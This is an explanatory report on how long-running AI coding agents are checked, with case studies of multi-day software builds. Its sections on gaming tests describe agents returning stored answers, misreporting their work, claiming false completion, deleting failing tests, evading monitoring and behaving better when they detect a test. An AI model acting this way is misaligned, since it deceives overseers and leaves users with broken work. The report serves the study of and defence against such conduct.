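The stronger model approved 40% of the changes that didn't help and rejected 38% of those that helped. It could measure the size of a page, but it couldn't know how much page size mattered to the simulated users.

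In a control task, the evaluators had the full list of requirements, such as a form with an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model made no wrong approvals. Self-approval was still wrong half the time because it included no check of the agent's claims against the list.

Park and Choi conclude that for goals like signups, the evaluator should be a separate process that ignores the agent's account of its work. It should read databases, website statistics and records that nobody can overwrite. If nothing has improved, the evaluator writes a rejection that the agent must read at the start of the next cycle.

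The experiment supports only part of this proposal. The separate evaluator was bound to get a perfect score, because it read the same signup count that Park and Choi used to score it. Self-approval was a weak baseline, since nobody asked the agent to examine its work critically. Park and Choi also didn't test a version in which the working agent saw the signup count and decided for itself which changes to keep. The results therefore show that an evaluator needs access to the outcome, but not that it has to be separate from the agent.

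The experiment was also small, with one agent model and three runs per evaluator, and the size of the effect depends on the simulator's formula. Real signups arrive slowly and vary by chance, so an evaluator that looks for an increase after every change would often be wrong. A single number can also be misleading, as when the count rose after the agent removed a step that verified users' email addresses. The stronger model had rejected such a change because it would bring in unverified signups, a reason many companies would accept.

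### Two harnesses that separate checking from doing

Ma and colleagues built a harness with three roles, usually all played by the same model. A manager turns the task into an explicit list of conditions and chooses the next piece of work. An executor does that piece in a fresh context. An auditor then reports what the executor has achieved. It may inspect the result but not change it. The manager can mark a condition complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. The auditor sees the executor's short report, which helps it find the relevant files, but not the full record of the executor's work.

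One task was to build the database program SQLite with added code that records which lines run. The list of conditions covered where the source came from, where the program was built, whether the recording code was present, whether users could start the program from any folder, and whether the original archive was intact. The auditor checked some of these in each round. An agent without the harness did much of the task but missed a necessary condition.

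StructAgent divides the work in a similar way. A planner proposes the next step, an actor attempts it, and a verifier records each requirement as pending, verified or invalidated. Claims by the planner or actor don't change this shared record. In the spreadsheet task, the verifier rejected the early claim and kept the task open until all 21 cells were filled.

The table compares each harness with the same model in a simpler setup, on benchmarks of desktop and command-line tasks.

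| Harness | Model | Benchmark | Simpler setup | With the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | 34 tasks from OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 35.3% |
| StructAgent | Qwen3.5-9B | OSWorld-Verified | 27.0% | 46.9% |
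| StructAgent | Qwen3.5-27B | OSWorld-Verified | 31.6% | 62.2% |
| StructAgent | MiniMax-M3 | OSWorld-Verified | 75.2% | 78.9% |

These gains can't be credited to verification alone, because both harnesses also added planning and a written record, and neither team tested its system with only the checker removed. On OSWorld 2.0, LongHorizon-Harness could also use the command line, while the simpler setup had only the screen. Another framework, Agent S3, reached 60.2% with Qwen3.5-27B, so most of StructAgent's gain with that model was possible without its rules for verified progress.

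Wu and colleagues compared two versions of the verifier on 354 finished runs. One received only screenshots, while the other could also inspect files, web addresses and the state of programs. The second version approved 81% of the successful runs, up from 67%, and its approvals were about as accurate. The extra evidence therefore mainly kept the verifier from rejecting successful runs.

A separate checker also makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues examined 83 failed runs and blamed the verifier for 30% of them, about as many as they blamed on the planner or the actor. With LongHorizon-Harness, Opus 4.7 scored lower on 10 of the 34 tasks, falling from full marks to zero on two of them. Ma and colleagues note that if the manager misunderstands a condition, the auditor can confidently confirm a wrong answer.

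The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the harness's tokens, depending on the benchmark. In total, the harness used 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler setup on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because it avoided some wasted work. In one run without the harness, an agent repeated the same failed interaction with a program for more than 400 steps.

### Self-checking or a separate checker

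A plan can require the agent to check its result at the end, which is cheap because the agent already knows what it changed and where to look. Many false claims of completion come from agents that don't look at all. In *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control robots, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false completion claims without observing the scene again, and for Codex the figure was 92.1%.

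Some recent models judge their own work fairly well. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gave agents 75 attempts at robot tasks and asked them to report whether they had succeeded. Going by the reported percentages, OpenAI's Astra claimed success 57 times and was right 54 times, or 95%. Anthropic's Opus was right in about 73% of its success claims in each of two harnesses. Astra's claims were more accurate partly because it succeeded more often, but it also claimed success on a smaller share of its failures, 15% compared with 27% and 34% for Opus. These tasks differ too much from Advani's to show how fast self-judgment is improving.

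The best argument for a separate checker is that an agent can have the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final images the robot agent had already received recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents also had a long history of trying to complete the task, which may have influenced how they read the images.

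A fresh judge does much worse when it has to rely on a record of the run. Advani asked five models, using several prompts, to tell false claims of success from true ones in the customer-service conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, none scored above 0.65. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages, and giving them the full task description didn't help.

A simple statistical program trained on the wording of labeled conversations scored about 0.83. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations flagged as most suspicious by the program, they would find 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% if they used the best judge's rankings instead. But half of the program's alarms would be false, and it did much worse on a type of customer service it had not been trained on.

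The agent can look for mistakes as it works, when they are easy to fix, and a separate checker can decide whether a unit of work is finished. The checker should inspect the files, the database or the running program, and use the agent's report only to find what to inspect.

### Whether a second copy of the same model is independent enough

The easiest separate checker to set up is a fresh session of the model that did the work. But it has the same training, so it may miss the same errors. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even a few shared errors make a check much less useful.

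Models seem to be lenient towards their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written each answer. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the analysis allowed for some models being more lenient in general and some errors being harder to spot. Since the models didn't know which answers were theirs, they couldn't have favoured them deliberately. Whatever led a model to make a mistake presumably also made the mistake look right when the model judged it.

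Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested how much a different model helps in finding errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song had 150 errors planted in them. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude found 64 of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

But GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

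Starting a new session by itself made Claude's reviews only slightly better than those in the session where it had written the work, and the difference was not statistically significant. A second review in the original session was worse than a single review in a new session, so repeatedly asking an agent whether it is sure may do harm.

Different models also share errors. In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were unrelated, about 54 errors would have been missed by both models, but the actual number was 65. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. Choosing two of the best models therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

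*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives limits on what a pair of checkers can achieve. Suppose each accepts 10% of false claims. Both accept 1% of false claims if their errors are unrelated, and 10% if they are always wrong about the same claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the study found for models' written judgments, both accept a little over 3%, so a second checker still helps, but less than it would if the errors were unrelated. Using models from different families lowered the correlation but did not eliminate the shared errors.

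This problem may grow as agents improve. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weaker models make errors that are easier for a checker to reject, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model's errors are more likely to look correct to another model too.

A second copy of the model is most useful when it can get evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. For example, if it runs the program, a crash reveals a problem even if both copies judged the code correct. When no such test is available, a person or a very different model can contribute more than a second copy.

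## When agents pass the test without doing the work

An agent games a success test when it passes the test by a disallowed shortcut instead of doing the intended work. Researchers also call this reward hacking. From the outside, it can look the same as several outcomes that are more innocent.

Suppose that, in the port of the hotel-booking service, the new "show booking" endpoint passes all 2,000 recorded requests. The agent may still have made an honest error, such as mishandling bookings on February 29, which no recorded request covers. It may have interpreted an ambiguous specification, for example by ignoring both time stamps in each response when the plan exempts "the time stamp" from the comparison. It may have found a loophole that the company would accept, such as reusing code from another of the company's services. Or the endpoint may recognize the recorded requests and return stored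 answers without reading the database. Only the last is gaming, because the company would object and nothing in the plan could reasonably be read as permission.

It is harder to establish whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. According to *Why do models task game*, models that misreport their work often show no plan to do so in their written reasoning, which may simply introduce a summary of what they did. Evaluators therefore mostly judge actions. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies the task disallows.

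### Why long unattended runs raise the risk

A longer run gives an agent more time to find a weakness in a test. In SWE-Marathon, some shortcut attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more but used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as runs without shortcuts on the same task. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that agents able to run code have many unintended ways to solve a task.

Long projects are also more likely to contain a part that the agent cannot do. Desai and colleagues describe an agent that had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing software on many servers. After about 25 steps, it concluded that doing the work honestly was infeasible and began planning a way around the checks. Another agent worked on a C compiler for more than 500 steps before it gave up on the remaining language features and started producing the expected outputs directly.

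Training may make agents more likely to game tests. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that using reinforcement learning to train them to reason raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Allowing more reasoning on each task raised the rate slightly, with mixed results across environments.

Small risks add up when nobody reviews the work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. In about 1 in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. These acts included gaming, but also uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. If each of the 65 units in the hotel port carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such act would be 15%. OpenAI advised users to supervise the model's work, especially on long runs.

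### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
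|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures understates the model's ability if it could have done some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding a weakness as equal to doing the work. Leaving them out is fair if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and could not do, but overstates its ability if it cheated mostly on tasks it could not do. This method also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

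The formula for the horizon helps to explain the range. On METR's curve, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)^*β*, where *h* is the 50% horizon. If the odds rise by a factor *k* at every length, the horizon rises by a factor of *k*^(1/*β*). With a *β* of 0.6, as in the earlier example, raising the odds 6.7-fold makes the horizon 24 times as long, which takes it from 11.3 to 270 hours.

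This change may involve few runs. If the curve's slope stays the same, an agent with an 11.3-hour horizon would complete a 16-hour task 45% of the time, and one with a 270-hour horizon would complete it 84% of the time. The suite has five tasks of at least 16 hours, so with six runs on each, the difference is about 12 of 30 runs. This estimate is rough because shorter tasks also affect the curve, but the suite has no tasks long enough to measure performance at 270 hours.

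The tasks also come from about 80 families of related tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), so a single weakness could affect several tasks in a family. The effect was smaller for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* gives its horizon as 5.7 hours under the standard rules and 13 hours with the gamed runs counted.

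GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggested to METR that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. A client with only one success test has no such evidence.

### The audit of SWE-Marathon

Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 runs on their benchmark. A language model read each run's record, the submitted files and the test output, and gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 meant the agent had taken some step towards a shortcut, such as probing the final tests. A score of at least 0.85 meant it had submitted work containing a deliberate bypass. They found attempts in 179 runs (13.8%) and submitted bypasses in 132 (10.2%). None of the 132 received a passing score.

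The rates differed greatly between models. These are the four with 200 runs each:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Runs with a submitted bypass | Share of runs with a submitted bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 52 | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 44 | 22.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 11 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 1 | 0.5% |

The models differed in how often they attempted a bypass and in how often they then submitted one. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 52 of the 57 runs where it attempted one, and Opus 4.7 did so in one of ten. The harness may matter too, since gaming accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex.

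This kind of audit can detect only bypasses that leave a trace. If an agent tunes its program to the visible tests without saying so, its record can look like that of an honest run. A bypass that both the tests and the auditor missed would count as an honest pass, so the result of zero means that the tests stopped every bypass the audit identified. Desai and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds. The rates could also be too high, because the labels come from a single pass and the judge may have flagged some honest runs.

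Audits based on a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to.

### The gap between visible and held-out tests

A different approach is to compare an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on tests it cannot. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a user would. The specification requires the features to work together, so a program that follows it should pass both sets.

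Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and held-out pass rates tended to widen with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten do not exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, though, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

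Most of the gap does not come from disallowed shortcuts, although Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. In a typical case, an agent built a database program that could join two tables and could group rows, but failed on a query that did both. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say this was not deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare.

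They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without using SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which its development tests had not covered. The benchmark therefore measures how much a visible pass rate overstates a program's quality, whatever the cause.

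One run shows how a harness can turn a shortcut into the final result. On the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The harness kept whichever version had the best visible score, so the later version became the final result.

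More attempts do not reliably help. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code that run on graphics chips, and a hidden test measured whether training a whole AI model became faster. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a gain on the hidden test by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. In some of these tasks, the agent probably sped up the code without gaming the test, since a faster part does not always make the whole faster.

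### Results for newer models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

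Later models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less often on several tests. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and deliberately made a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of runs, so it usually failed without cheating. On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as Astra.

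In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model was tested in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than gaming a test. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using.

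Such rates depend heavily on the tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, still in development, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the test in about 80% of runs on an early version of MirrorCode. Its successor, Opus 4.7, tried to do so in only 5% of its SWE-Marathon runs.

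Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. In one environment, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, and models can often detect a test without being told, published cheating rates will be lower than the rates clients see. METR warned in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp drop in visible misbehavior could mean that later models had learned to avoid detection.

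### Remedies and what they cost an honest agent

Held-out tests are the most direct protection against stored answers. The hotel company could record a third week of requests and keep it where the agent cannot read it. But an honest agent gets no feedback on some of its mistakes, and it may fail a test of something the plan never mentioned. Desai and colleagues argue that fully hidden tests can require overly specific instructions on long tasks, because engineers normally get feedback as they work. Most of their tasks therefore include visible checks too. The company should avoid reporting the held-out score after every attempt, or the agent could gradually fit its program to those tests too.

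More thorough visible tests have mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

Scoring in a separate environment means moving only the finished work to a clean machine with fresh copies of the tests, so nothing else the agent changed in its workspace can affect the result. The most sophisticated bypass in SWE-Marathon relied on answers from the visible tests, and it failed because the scoring process rebuilt its checks from the specification. Cutting off the internet would not have stopped it, since the agent did everything on its own machine. A legitimate program can fail on a clean machine if it needs software that the agent installed while working, so the plan should list what the scoring machine contains.

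When work must pass several different kinds of test, a shortcut that gets past one may still be caught by another. But each added test can also reject good work. If three tests each wrongly reject 5% of good units, and do so independently, an honest agent has to redo about 14% of its good units.

A person or another model can also review how the agent reached its result. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of gamed units and 5% of honest ones. If one unit in ten is gamed, two thirds of the flagged units are gamed, but if one in a hundred is, the share falls to 15%. As models improve and game fewer units, a larger share of flags will fall on honest work, so reviewers should look more closely at a flagged unit before rejecting it. They also need to check the agent's account against its code. When peralice first skimmed Fable 5.2's flagged runs, the model's explanations made the graders look mistaken,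 but its code used different numbers from the ones it had reported.

Asking the agent to review its own work for gaming is less dependable. In the earlier version of the SpecBench study, a self-review after each improvement lowered the gaming rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-chip tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimization problems.

Clearer instructions are the simplest remedy and can have a large effect. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Nishimura-Gasparian found that common measures of this kind, applied while the model is working, do not fully eliminate gaming. A broad prohibition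 can also block legitimate work, such as reading documentation online.

The hotel company could add the instruction "Compute every response from the database" to its plan. The plan's rule for marking an endpoint as blocked also helps, because it gives the agent an acceptable way to report failure on the endpoints where it would otherwise gain most from a shortcut.

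## Software projects that agents built over days

In 2026 several companies published accounts of agents that worked on one piece of software for between a day and two weeks. The companies chose their own projects and tests and decided what counted as success, whereas in a benchmark the designers make those choices. The table gives the figures the companies reported.

| Project | Run time | Agents | Code produced | Reported cost |
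|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool (OpenAI) | 25 hours | 1 | 30,000 lines | 13 million tokens |
| Web browser (Cursor) | About a week | Up to about 2,000 at once | Over 1 million lines | Trillions of tokens |
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 2 weeks | 16 | 100,000 lines | Just under $20,000 |
| Next.js replacement (Cloudflare) | 1 week | Over 800 sessions | Not reported | About $1,100 |
| Port of Bun (Anthropic) | 11 days | 64 | About 1 million lines | About $165,000 |
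| Test migration (Asana) | 2 weeks | Up to 4 | Not reported | About $12,000 |

### A design tool in 25 hours

Choi (2026), in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, describes giving OpenAI's coding agent an empty project folder and a detailed specification for a design tool, a program for laying out the screens of websites and apps. Codex then worked without interruption, using four text files as its memory:

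- The specification listed the goals, the things the tool did not need to do, the hard limits and a "done when" section with checks and a demonstration.
- The plan divided the work into milestones small enough to finish in one pass, each with commands to test it. If a test failed, Codex had to repair the fault before moving on. The plan also recorded decisions, so that Codex would not keep reversing them.
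- The runbook told Codex to follow the plan, keep each change small and run the tests after every milestone.
- The status file recorded finished work, next steps, the reasons for decisions and known faults. Choi could leave for hours and still follow what had happened.

After each milestone, Codex ran its tests, built the program and used other software to look for common coding errors. The finished tool let people edit shapes and text, work on the same design in several browser tabs, restore earlier versions and export a design as code. Choi calls it "not perfect or production-ready".

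Choi credits the files with keeping the agent on task but reports no run without them, so their effect is unknown. Choi also judged the result. A successful build shows that the code fits together, but someone has to use a design tool to find out whether it is any good.

### A web browser in a week

Cursor's browser project used far more agents, with no human guidance during a run. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Lin, the engineer who led the project, describes several earlier designs that failed. A single agent, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a detailed plan but lost track of it and kept announcing success far too early. Lin then had an agent draw up a dependency graph and started other agents on its parts, but they had no way to report problems to one another. When agents shared a file and used locks to claim tasks, 20 of them did about as much work as one to three.

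Lin next put one agent in charge of planning, assigning tasks to the others, reviewing code, combining the results and deciding when the project was finished. The agent sometimes stopped assigning work, did tasks itself or declared the project finished too early, and Lin concluded that it had too many roles.

In the final design, a root planner divides the project among subplanners, which can divide their parts further. The planners write no code. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the project, then sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and departures from the instructions. The planner can then change its plan without waiting for the other workers. Lin's January post for Cursor, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes an earlier system with a judge, which the final design doesn't have. Lin also removed an agent that checked every change before merging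 it, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

The agents had copies of the official web standards, the error messages of the Rust compiler, and screenshots to compare with reference images. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that people could stop a run but not steer it. Between runs, however, Lin revised the instructions and the harness.

*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser its agents built "kind of works". Two days after Cursor's post, a programmer tried to compile the published code and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) also found that automatic checks were failing and that none of the last 100 versions compiled cleanly. Cursor then added build instructions, and Willison,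 in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, got the browser running with visible display faults. In a later demonstration, it loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly. JavaScript, which many websites need, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building it.

The broken versions were partly a design choice. When Lin required every commit (a saved change to the code) to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. So Lin allowed small errors, and reports that their rate stayed constant.

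A constant error rate can leave a program broken most of the time. At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits an hour. If 1% of them broke the build and each break took ten minutes to repair, there would be an average of 1.7 unrepaired breaks at any moment. Assuming breaks occur independently, the browser would compile about 19% of the time. At a 3% error rate, it would compile less than 1% of the time. Lin concludes that such a system needs a separate version in which an agent repairs the remaining errors before release. Cursor's first post did not point readers to such a version.

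The outside inspection covered 100 commits, only six minutes of work at the peak rate, so it does not show how often the browser compiled during the rest of the week.

Other engineers criticized the quality of the code. Oliver Medhurst, who previously worked at Mozilla, told The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* that getting the browser to work at all was impressive, but that it was "definitely not a good browser engine". He pointed out that two other browser projects, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each. Later that month, Willison (2026) described a basic page renderer that one engineer and one agent had built in three days with 20,000 lines. The two programs may differ in what they can do, but the comparison shows that line count is a poor measure of what a project has achieved.

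Lin blames several faults on the instructions. Agents told to implement the web standards spent time on obscure features, and they neglected speed until Lin set explicit time limits. The browser was supposed to be built from scratch, but the agents used an existing library for page layout because nobody had told them which libraries to avoid. A list of forbidden libraries solved this problem in a later run.

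### Building against an existing program

The agents that built Anthropic's C compiler had a better test. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run, and GCC, an established compiler, already did this correctly. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new compiler in Rust, without internet access. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

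The project had no lead agent. Each fresh session picked the next obvious problem, claimed it by creating a small text file, and deleted the file when the work was done. These file locks worked even though locks had failed at Cursor, perhaps partly because each task had its own file and the version-control program git rejected a second claim to the same task. Cursor's agents all had to edit one shared file. The teams also used different models, so the lock design may not explain the whole difference.

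Carlini spent most of the effort on the agents' working environment, including the tests. The test program printed only a few lines and put the details in a log to save space in the context window. The program also had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because Claude would otherwise spend hours running them. Each agent's sample stayed the same between runs so that the agent could tell when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents and together covered all the files. Near the end, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to stop such changes.

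While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly, and if it failed, the agents could return some of those files to GCC and try again. Halving the selection each time finds one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten builds. This method let different agents look for different bugs. Some files failed only when combined with another, so finding them required a further search for pairs.

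The finished compiler can build Linux for three families of processors, as well as several databases and the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini used. However, it needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because the code it generates for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it compiles also run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes frequently broke existing features.

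Anthropic published the source code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. The reported cost covers the use of the model but not Carlini's work on the tests.

Cloudflare's agents also had an existing program to imitate. Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, but it is awkward to run on Cloudflare's servers. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes vinext, a replacement that accepts the same website code. Faulkner spent a couple of hours with Claude deciding what to build and in what order, then gave it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and its tests. If the tests passed, the change was added to the project. If they failed, Claude got the error messages and tried again. The project eventually had more than 1,700 tests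 of the code and 380 tests in a real browser, including some taken directly from Next.js.

Faulkner worked on the project throughout the week. Some of Claude's changes looked right but did not match how Next.js behaves, and Faulkner regularly had to correct its course and recognize dead ends. Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, said in Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* that "no [human] hands have been on the keyboard". Both accounts can be true if Claude typed the code and Faulkner directed it, but in that case the project is poor evidence of what agents can do unattended.

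Vinext covered 94% of the functions that Next.js 16 offers developers, but a website that needs one of the others may fail. At launch, for example, vinext could not generate static pages in advance, a feature many sites rely on. One US government site was already using it, but InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026) notes that Cloudflare labeled it experimental and untested at scale. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* criticizes the announcement for burying this warning in the middle after opening with the claim that vinext is a drop-in replacement.

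Cloudflare had tried to rebuild Next.js once before and failed. Faulkner credits the later success to better models, good documentation, the existing tests and Vite, a build tool that already provided much of what the project needed. Faulkner doubts that the project would have gone nearly as well if any one of these had been missing.

### Replacing software already in use

The best-documented build published in the second half of 2026 is the port of Bun from Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) appeared in July, after the new version was in use. Bun's test suite contains about a million assertions, or individual checks, and is written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions.

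The agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Sumner's account covers 11 days, so much of the work came after the first translation, as the agents got the code to compile and pass the tests. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Sumner describes spending most of those days reading the agents' output, looking for faults and having Claude change the process that produced them. When the same mistake appeared in many files, the team changed the translation rule and had agents redo those files.

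The port passed the whole test suite, a million checks, before Sumner merged it. Anthropic reports that 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but not in the new one, turned up afterwards and that the team fixed them. On one test of repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609.

Anthropic has shipped the new version of Bun inside Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy, which supports this. Regular use is a much harder test than a demonstration, and none of the other builds has comparable evidence. But the count of regressions comes from Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model that did the port.

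Most old programs have no test suite that can run on both the original and a version in another language. When Mike Krieger of Anthropic ported an internal Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend, Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the output. Krieger ran the entire port three times, discarding the first two results and revising the rules after each. Once the seven scenarios passed, Claude wrote broader tests and spent four nights running them and fixing the failures.

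At the software company Asana, the agents' task was to rewrite tests, because the old testing library was no longer maintained. A passing test is weak evidence of good work in this case, since a test that checks nothing also passes. Moore (2026) reports in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, relying on an account published by OpenAI, that an engineer looked in twice a day and reviewed every change before accepting it. Asana had estimated that the job would take at least five years and cost about $6 million. How much the agents saved is uncertain because nobody carried out the original plan.

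### Harness practices and newer models

Several of these builds use methods that Anthropic recommended in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* in November 2025. According to Seven Mental's summary of the same title, the harness was meant to prevent two failures. An agent might try to build everything at once and fill its context window with half-finished work, or it might declare the project complete too early.

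In Anthropic's harness, an initializer agent runs once. It expands the user's request into a list of more than 200 features, each marked as passing or failing, and writes a start-up script and a progress file. Each later session works on one feature, tests it, updates the files and saves the change in git. The next session can read the git history to learn what happened and restore the last working version if a change breaks something. Osmani adds that the instructions forbid removing or editing tests, because agents often delete failing tests so that all the remaining ones pass.

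Newer models need less of this structure, as the table shows.

| Practice | Purpose | Later experience |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh session before the context window fills | Keeps the agent from wrapping up early | Anthropic dropped it with Opus 4.5 |
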